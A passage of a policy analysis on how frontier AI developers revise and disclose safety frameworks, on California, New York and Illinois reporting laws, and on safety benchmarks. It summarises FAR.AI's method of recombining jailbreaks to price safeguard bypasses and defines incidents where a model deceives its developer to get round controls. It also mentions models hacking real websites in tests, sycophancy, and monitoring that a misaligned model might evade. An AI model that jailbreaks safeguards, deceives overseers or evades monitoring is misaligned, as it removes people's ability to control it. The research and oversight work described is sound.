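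Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed, or moved to another document or a non-binding section. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48% of all changes. Neither figure is quite right, because a new clause can also give the developer more freedom.

Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the pattern held in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. So developers were about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but more likely to describe it vaguely, as Google DeepMind did with "sharpened".

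Zhu doesn't infer that anyone intended to mislead. The employees who write changelogs may just be proud of what they have added. The SaferAI researchers also point out that a company could strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public document. But readers can't rely on developers' accounts to learn what was weakened, because the announcement of a revision that weakens ten commitments may clearly identify only three.

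### One human coder and several language models

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude, made by one of the developers in the study, did the first pass using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then decided the doubtful cases, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries as a check.

They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. Their agreement on announcement was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. In the sample, their codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's.

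During the coding, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu re-examined disputed entries and found that developers' accounts had at least hinted at many changes previously marked silent. The strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. "Between half and two-thirds" is therefore a safer description of the strict result than 64%.

The study also doesn't compare AI developers with another industry. Nobody has calculated the same rate for banks' risk policies or hospitals' safety rules, so it is unclear whether AI developers are unusually secretive or typical.

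### What the law requires after a revision

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

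The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, and include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing. A justification explains why a developer changed its framework, but Anthropic's account shows that a developer can explain this thoroughly without identifying most of the individual changes. The European duty is better because it covers how the framework changed, though a general statement like Microsoft's might satisfy it. Microsoft's change also shows a side effect of legal minimums, because Microsoft halved how often it had to hold reviews when it aligned them with the law.

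There is no sign yet that the laws have helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. The European rules have had little opportunity to affect disclosure, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), after every revision in the study. xAI's revision of 30 June 2026 is more troubling. It contained 44 material changes, including the removal of the numerical limit on dishonesty, and Zhu found no published account of it. Whether xAI owed the public a justification depends partly on the term that California's law leaves undefined.

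### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change to a commitment, along with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. An entry for Google DeepMind's research threshold might look like this:

> We weakened the AI research threshold by removing the figure and the fixed baseline. It used to read "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" and now reads "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

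This would take little work, because the developer already has both texts and knows what it meant to change. Even the Anthropic rewrite would need only 86 entries. The duty would be unusually easy to enforce, since comparing the two public documents would reveal any omitted entry. The AI Office already receives every update, so it could calculate each signatory's silent revision rate without new powers.

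A developer could still call a weakening a clarification, or decide that a change wasn't material, much as companies do under the European sustainability standards. Printing the old and new wording side by side would largely prevent mislabeling, because readers could see for themselves whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. Requiring developers to list every removed or reworded commitment, and mark the material ones, would help readers check the judgments about materiality. Developers should also have to disclose changes when they replace a file under the same version label, and keep old versions online.

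If regulators published the silent revision rate, developers would have a reason to lower it. The easiest way would be to list more changes, which is what readers want, so this metric is harder to game than most. The greater risk is that developers would write fewer and vaguer commitments. A developer that promised only to manage risks "appropriately" would never need to revise that promise, so it would score perfectly on this metric.

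## AI risk reports: free-form, by questionnaire and under law

Readers need regular reports to see what a developer does, because a list of changes shows only what it now promises. The rules for these reports vary widely in strictness. Most companies choose what to publish about AI risk. Some have answered a voluntary questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Since January 2026, California law has also required developers of the largest models to publish or file certain documents, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

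### What companies write when they can choose

Saeri and colleagues studied which AI risks companies acknowledge in free-form disclosures. They selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and searched them for 165 terms such as "algorithmic bias" and "prompt injection". A language model compared each matching passage with 24 risks from an MIT catalogue. A person then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk.

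A company got credit just for recognising that a risk existed, even if it described no response. Intel, for example, got credit on fraud risk for writing that language models "can be manipulated to generate or spread misinformation, phishing emails". That is true of any company's language models, so it is boilerplate by the standard used for annual reports.

Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies didn't acknowledge any AI risks. In the random group, about 65 of the 100 didn't. Each company in that group represents nine companies, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is (32 + 9 × 65) ÷ 1,000, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%.

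Most of the risks that companies mentioned were not among those that experts consider worst. In a companion survey, 272 specialists judged how much harm each risk was likely to cause by 2030.

| Risk | Acknowledged by (of the 100 largest companies) | Among the experts' five most severe |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 | Yes |
| Fraud and scams | 29 | No |
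| False information | 16 | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4 | Yes |
| Misalignment | 2 | No |
| Developers racing at the expense of safety | 0 | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 0 | Yes |

Across the risks, severity and acknowledgement had a rank correlation of −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 35 companies in the second row are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because that category covers both malware and biological weapons. A bank that worries about hackers counts the same as a developer that worries about pandemics.

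Saeri and colleagues think companies report the risks that affect their own finances and neglect those that harm other people. A discrimination lawsuit is expensive for the company that loses it, while a reckless race between developers would mostly harm others. A company that acknowledged the race might also have to explain its own part in it. The European test of double materiality, which covers harm to the public, is meant to catch such omissions.

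Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported a safeguard against AI risk and 68 acknowledged a risk, so at least three reported a safeguard without acknowledging any of the 24 risks the researchers looked for. The researchers had planned to match each safeguard to a risk, but dropped the plan because companies rarely gave enough detail.

The coding looks sound. The model agreed with human coders more closely (0.64 to 0.88) than the human coders agreed with each other (0.43 to 0.72) on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers also emailed 173 companies to check for missed documents, but only 16 replied.

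### The developers missing from the sample

Because Saeri and colleagues chose companies by market value, they left out developers that weren't publicly listed at the time, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They also excluded model cards because these describe individual systems, not company policy. Both choices are reasonable for a survey of large companies, but they make the survey a poor guide to frontier AI developers.

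In one study, 11 of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 2 acknowledged misalignment. Including Anthropic, whose Risk Reports have a section on misalignment, would have raised the share acknowledging misalignment from 15% to 21%. The study also didn't count model cards, where developers tend to publish their tests for dangerous capabilities.

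The result for companies in general is more certain. When companies choose which risks to report, readers can't tell whether a company that doesn't mention a risk is managing it or ignoring it. Saeri and colleagues propose narrowing that choice in three steps. Every large company would first report on a few common risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. It would then add the risks its industry is most exposed to, such as fraud for banks, and finally those that come with its role in AI, such as building or deploying models.

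### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The closest thing to a common international form is the OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. The framework, launched in February 2025, is a set of questions about how an organisation manages AI risk. Answering is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports.

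Saeri and colleagues report that a review for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope, and hard to compare or verify. The reviewers recommended tailoring guidance to an organisation's size and role in AI.

An invented question shows why role matters. Suppose the form says:

> How does your organisation identify and evaluate AI risks?

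A model developer might describe its tests for biological weapons, while a telephone company that bought a customer service chatbot might describe the questions it asked the supplier. Even if both answers were honest and thorough, a reader couldn't tell which organisation was more careful. Similarly, the first reports under the European sustainability standards weren't comparable, despite hundreds of shared datapoints.

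The OECD released a second version in May 2026. It replaced open-ended questions with more structured ones and wrote separate questions for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that deploy them. The new version also covers AI agents and systemic risks, with indicative thresholds, and the OECD invites organisations to describe situations in which their systems could pose an intolerable risk.

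This should make the answers easier to compare, but it can also make them less informative. If a form offers "tests for biological misuse" as an option, a developer that ran one weak test and a developer that spent three months on the problem can both truthfully choose it. Comparing their answers would not reveal the difference. A count of outside tests has the same problem, since a company could raise it with one-day visits.

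As Saeri and colleagues point out, the form still doesn't require organisations to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. An organisation could describe its whole process for managing AI risk without naming any specific risk.

An existing standard for managing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42001, handles omissions better. It requires a statement that lists every control in the standard, with a written justification for including it or leaving it out. A reader of that statement could see the gaps, just as the pollutant list exposed the railway company's missing figures, although a company can still write a bad justification. A list can also be too long. The risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, has 72 subcategories of practice, and a company that had to write about all of them would probably produce a lot of filler.

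Even a perfect form would not solve the problem of who fills it in. The organisations in the first round volunteered, and the companies with the most to hide had no reason to do so.

### What California requires developers to write

California's SB 53 removed that choice for frontier developers. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because voluntary reports had been inconsistent. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

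The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires four kinds of document. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from using models inside the company, and report critical safety incidents to the same office.

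Counting each required item by the form of its answer gives this result:

| Document | Items | Number | Date | Yes or no | Contact detail or list | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Transparency report: basic facts | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Transparency report: risk summaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Summary of risk from internal use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
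| Incident report | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 26 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 19 |

None of the 26 items requires a number as an answer. The items with the most standardised answers, such as the model's release date and the languages it supports, don't indicate how dangerous the model is. A developer can put figures in its risk summaries, and many will, but it decides which figures to include and how to calculate them.

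The law does standardise the subject, which is catastrophic risk. It defines this as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers therefore can't write only about discrimination, the risk that the largest companies acknowledged most often, and leave out catastrophic risks.

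It also extends the duty to developers that would rather not report. As Lawfare, a legal news site, pointed out, SB 53 requires other developers to adopt practices that a few, such as Anthropic, already followed. When publication was voluntary, publishing a framework was some evidence that a developer took safety seriously. Now that careless developers have to publish one too, readers have to judge what it contains.

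Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore know that information was removed, which the European materiality filter does not guarantee.

### Two answers to the same requirement

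One of the four risk summaries covers "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Suppose two invented developers, Aster and Birch, release similar models in the same month. Aster writes:

> Four leading external organisations contributed to our assessment of catastrophic risks. We considered their feedback carefully before release.

Birch writes:

> One outside laboratory tested the release version for 20 working days with our safeguards switched off. It found two ways to obtain weapons advice. We have blocked the first, but the second still works in about one attempt in 50.

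Both answers arguably satisfy the law. Here is what a reader can take from them:

| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders take part? | Yes | Yes |
| How many organisations? | 4 | 1 |
| For how long? | Not stated | 20 working days |
| Which version did they test? | Not stated | The one released |
| What did they find? | Not stated | Two faults, one still open |

Only the first two rows allow a comparison, and they favour Aster, though its four organisations might have spent just an afternoon each. In the other rows, the reader learns that Birch answered and Aster didn't. Aster's missing answers are weak evidence about its testing, since a developer with excellent tests might also write two bland sentences because its lawyers advised it to.

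Birch has also given journalists, competitors and any future plaintiff a sentence to quote. If readers can't penalise Aster for what it left out, Birch has good reason to write more like Aster next time. The same thing happened with American risk sections, where courts and reviewers rarely objected to standard wording.

Adding the missing questions to the requirement would remove most of Aster's advantage.

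### Reporting incidents

California's incident form is the most standardised part of the law. Its four fields are the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

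The definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the form suggests. It covers four events:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

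So if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer apparently wouldn't have to report the theft under this section. The law's chapter on whistleblowers uses a wider definition, which also counts theft that causes property damage. Only the fourth event resembles a near miss, the category that Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report. The three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during tests probably wouldn't have required a report either, unless the models had deceived the company to do it. Readers know about them because Anthropic described them in a voluntary report.

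The public doesn't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of them each year. This will show whether incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but readers can't use it to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Publishing a count for each company would create a different problem, because a developer that looks harder finds more incidents, as Anthropic did with the website hacks. In the first years, a high count might indicate good monitoring. Mine inspectors' citations have less of this problem because someone other than the mine owner looks for violations.

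Saeri and colleagues found that, in most jurisdictions, large companies other than frontier developers have no confidential way to report AI incidents except under existing rules on cyberattacks and other critical incidents. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### Models at work inside the company

Developers use their most capable models internally, sometimes for months before release, to write code and help train the next generation. A transparency report doesn't cover a model that never goes on sale. California addresses internal use through the confidential summary, which is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

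The summary can contain almost anything. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. They propose 15 questions. By the same sorting as before, five call at least partly for a number, one for a position on a scale, and nine for text. Some examples:

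| Question | Form |
|---|---|
| What share of the computing power for running models internally goes to internally deployed models? | Number |
| What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Number and text |
| How long do models typically work without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Scale |
| Has the developer tried to get a model to fool its monitors? | Text |
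| Which internal uses are prohibited? | Text |

The second question is well designed because it asks both what share of changes experts review and how they review them. The share alone would be easy to game, since an engineer could count a two-second glance as a review. Asking about the method makes this harder, and because the developer also has to report the share, it can't describe an impressive method without disclosing that it applies to only 3% of changes.

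The answer to the first question can depend heavily on which models are counted. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work, such as building or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. Earlier writers counted only models that nobody outside the company can use. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its internal computing on a released model that helps build its successor, 10% on an unreleased model that does the same, and 30% on office chores with released models. It would report 70% under the first definition and 10% under the second. Two developers with identical practices could therefore report figures that differ sevenfold.

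Developers have serious reasons not to publish some of these answers. Disclosing a sudden rise in computing power for internal research could reveal a new project or push competitors to speed up their own. Details of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish coarse summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts bound to secrecy. To limit the burden, developers could run the benchmark tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

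This arrangement would help a regulator that acts on what it receives. But private reports alone apparently didn't reduce emissions in the American programme. Outside access to the systems may be more useful than either kind of report. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses, which the company could not have listed on a form.

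### New York, Illinois and the European code

The other two state laws follow California's closely. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version defined the covered models partly by their training cost, but legislators replaced this with California's definition, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains. The shared definition makes it easier for a developer to write one report for both states.

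Illinois followed in July 2026, becoming the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* opens with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

| | California | New York | Illinois | Main form of the answer |
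|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from 2028 | |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | From 2028 | Free text |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts and four risk summaries | The same | The same four summaries, similar basic facts | Free text, with a date and lists |
| Risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, from 2028 | Free text |
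| Critical incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Free text, with a date and a yes-or-no fact in California and New York |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 | A verdict on compliance |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the vendor Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026) give the Illinois dates. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the 72-hour deadline, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the contents of the model report.

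New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes them as identical. However, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail", a phrase that isn't in the California law. A developer whose framework devotes one general sentence to each of the ten subjects might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

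How much the wording matters will depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules under the Act and could, in principle, specify what "detail" means for each subject. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't gain time by postponing its conclusion.

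Reports under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice are likewise mostly free text. Signatories write one on each model for the AI Office. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must describe the model's past and expected uses, including any part it plays in building or evaluating other models. According to GovAI, they also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, as analysts do on earnings calls, but the public can't, because the reports go to the regulator.

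*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these developments as an emerging consensus, with Michigan and Massachusetts also considering bills based on published safety frameworks. The consensus covers which documents developers should write, but none of the three state laws prescribes a set of safety figures that every developer must calculate the same way.

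### Checking the reports

California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

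The bigger problem is finding a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

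Whistleblowers may be the best of these sources, because someone who knows that a company skipped a test can reveal an omission that no reader of the published report would notice. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who work on safety incidents and report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an internal channel for anonymous reports.

Outsiders should be able to see some breaches, such as the release of a new model without a transparency report. Whether other actions count as breaches depends on undefined words, such as "material" in the case of xAI's unexplained revision. A promise to manage risk "appropriately" would be even harder to enforce, because an attorney general would have to persuade a court of what was appropriate.

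From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they published. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied. This is closer to a financial audit than anything in the other two states, and it addresses the weakness that Stelling and colleagues admitted in their ratings, which took companies' documents at face value.

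But an auditor can only compare conduct with what the developer wrote. If Birch promises 20 days of outside testing and manages 15, it will fail the audit, while Aster will almost certainly pass if it promises to "engage with external experts as appropriate". A reader who saw only the two verdicts would be misled about both companies. An audit therefore makes precise frameworks more valuable to the public and riskier for the developer.

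California may also make audits compulsory. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the state might require independent verification, place auditors inside companies and widen incident reporting. Two other California laws cover auditors, but neither obliges a developer to hire one. One creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, with criteria due by May 2027, and the other creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports interest in compulsory audits in dozens of countries, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

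### How much to leave to developers

The main argument for leaving the format to developers is that governments don't yet know what to ask. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, John Bailey argues that states should start by requiring transparency because AI develops too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. A rule written in 2024 might have required scores on tests that every leading model now passes.

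*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, makes a similar case for SB 53. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious dangers. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets developers, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own practices, and gives public bodies some power to verify what they report. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports.

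Free text has also produced some of the most useful disclosures so far. Anthropic, for example, reported an eleven-month gap in its use of bioweapon classifiers on contractors' conversations, a subject no official would have thought to include in a questionnaire.

Singer and colleagues expect early decisions, including how detailed a framework has to be, to shape California's approach for years. The law currently gives developers a reason to be brief, because each specific promise is another one they could break. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of breaking each promise in a given year, independently of the others. With 10 promises, it has an 18% chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18), and with 40 the chance is 55%. The expected fines are small in both cases, at most $200,000 and $800,000 a year, but few companies want to be the first that the attorney general takes to court.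 Unless regulators require a minimum level of detail, as New York's wording might allow, the developer that promises most takes the greatest legal risk.

The argument about fast-changing technology is strong for safeguards and test scores but weaker for simple facts. The number of days outsiders spent with a model, and whether they had the version that went on sale, will mean much the same in 2030 as they do now. Developers required to report those facts could still decide how to make their models safe, and could still add ten pages of explanation. SB 53 already lets developers put the required information in a longer document such as a model card, so a few more fields wouldn't need a separate report.

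Questionnaires can change, too. The OECD replaced its own 15 months after launching it. Each replacement makes it harder to compare answers over time, so it would be better to keep a small core of questions unchanged and revise the rest. California has already scheduled similar reviews. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

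## Test scores as safety indicators

None of the three state laws requires a shared safety figure. Scores on standard tests are the obvious candidates, and outsiders can often run the tests without the developer's help. If test scores worked as well as tonnes of carbon dioxide do in climate reporting, a regulator could simply require them.

### The price of breaking a model's safeguards

The best example so far is the AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026 by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

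As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into parts and wrote software that recombines them into a vast number of new ones. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, because an attacker could keep reusing it. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with this software.

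| Model | Developer | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The last two figures are lower limits, which a failed search can produce. In an invented example, each new jailbreak costs $1 to generate and test. If one in 58 is universal, an attacker can expect to spend $58 to find one. If 42,000 attempts produce no universal ones, the true share is very probably below 3 in 42,000, or 1 in 14,000, so the expected cost is above $14,000.

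This is a much better indicator than most in earlier sections. It separates the best model from the worst by a factor of more than 200. Developers don't control the test, just as factories didn't control the air monitors that cast doubt on their reports. A developer with a low score also knows what to do about it, because FAR.AI published a minimum standard built entirely from defences that other developers already use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, says that passing doesn't guarantee security, but a model that fails is easy to jailbreak.

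But unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which stays the same, the price depends on FAR.AI's software. If FAR.AI adds better attacks next year, every price could fall even if no developer weakens its safeguards. The headline figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that jailbreaks differ in severity.

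FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appear, and developers have released several since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a rival set of tests, already covers some of them, but it measures the chance that a single attempt at an attack succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind has narrowed the gap since July.

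### Scores that rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve without any work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many supposed safety tests largely measured a model's general capabilities. The title term, modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

Their method has three steps:

1. Collect each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put all the tests on the same scale.
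2. Combine these into one capabilities score per model. This is a weighted sum, with weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible (statisticians call it the first principal component).
3. Rank the models by this score and by a safety test, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Across 26 chat models, the single capabilities score accounted for 71% of the variation in the ability tests. Its correlation with the safety tests varied enormously:

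| Safety test | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ability tests correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test did.

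A developer could expect better scores on both tests by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. The improvement is therefore almost no evidence of whether the developer kept a promise to work on safety. It may still matter to customers, who care whether the model repeats misconceptions but not why it stopped.

A negative correlation misleads in the other direction. More capable models in the study were more sycophantic, so a developer could work hard to reduce sycophancy and still report a worse score than last year's. A low correlation doesn't make a test good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because random numbers would also have one.

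Resistance to jailbreaks seems to be a better indicator in this respect. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that the strength of a model's safeguards had little to do with its capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) extended this kind of audit to tests of AI agents and found a fault in the scoring of one of them, R-Judge. Models read 571 records of agents' actions and judge which are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time:

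F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That score was higher than those of five of the 21 models compared, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A model that refuses every request could likewise get full marks on a test containing only harmful requests. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, avoids this by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests.

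### Tests that have become too easy

A fixed metric has to stay useful for years, but AI tests can become too easy within months. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, the technology news site QbitAI reported.

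*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 widely used tests, defines saturation as the point at which a test no longer reliably distinguishes the best models from each other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated by that definition. New tests weren't much less saturated than old ones, with a rate of 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those over five years old.

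Safety tests saturate too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from a set of five tests run by Stanford University:

| Company | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
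| Meta | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

On four of the tests, no two companies are more than 0.08 apart. Nearly all the difference between companies comes from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, on which OpenAI's model scored more than twice as high as xAI's. Averaging across the tests shrinks that gap to 0.98 for OpenAI against 0.84 for xAI, which makes both models appear to do well.

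A saturated test of dangerous abilities still shows that the model can do everything on it. If a company has promised stronger safeguards at that level, it must now put them in place. But the test can't show how far the model's abilities exceed that level. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explores whether researchers can predict performance on harder tasks from how a model solves the easy ones.

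When the best models have nearly mastered a test, developers usually move to a harder one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came without scores on two well-known tests that had reached this point. It adds that a developer might also drop a test for strategic reasons. Readers can't tell which reason applied, so a reporting rule would need to specify who decides when to retire a test. It would also need to make developers report scores on both the old test and its replacement for a year.

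### Models that recognise a test

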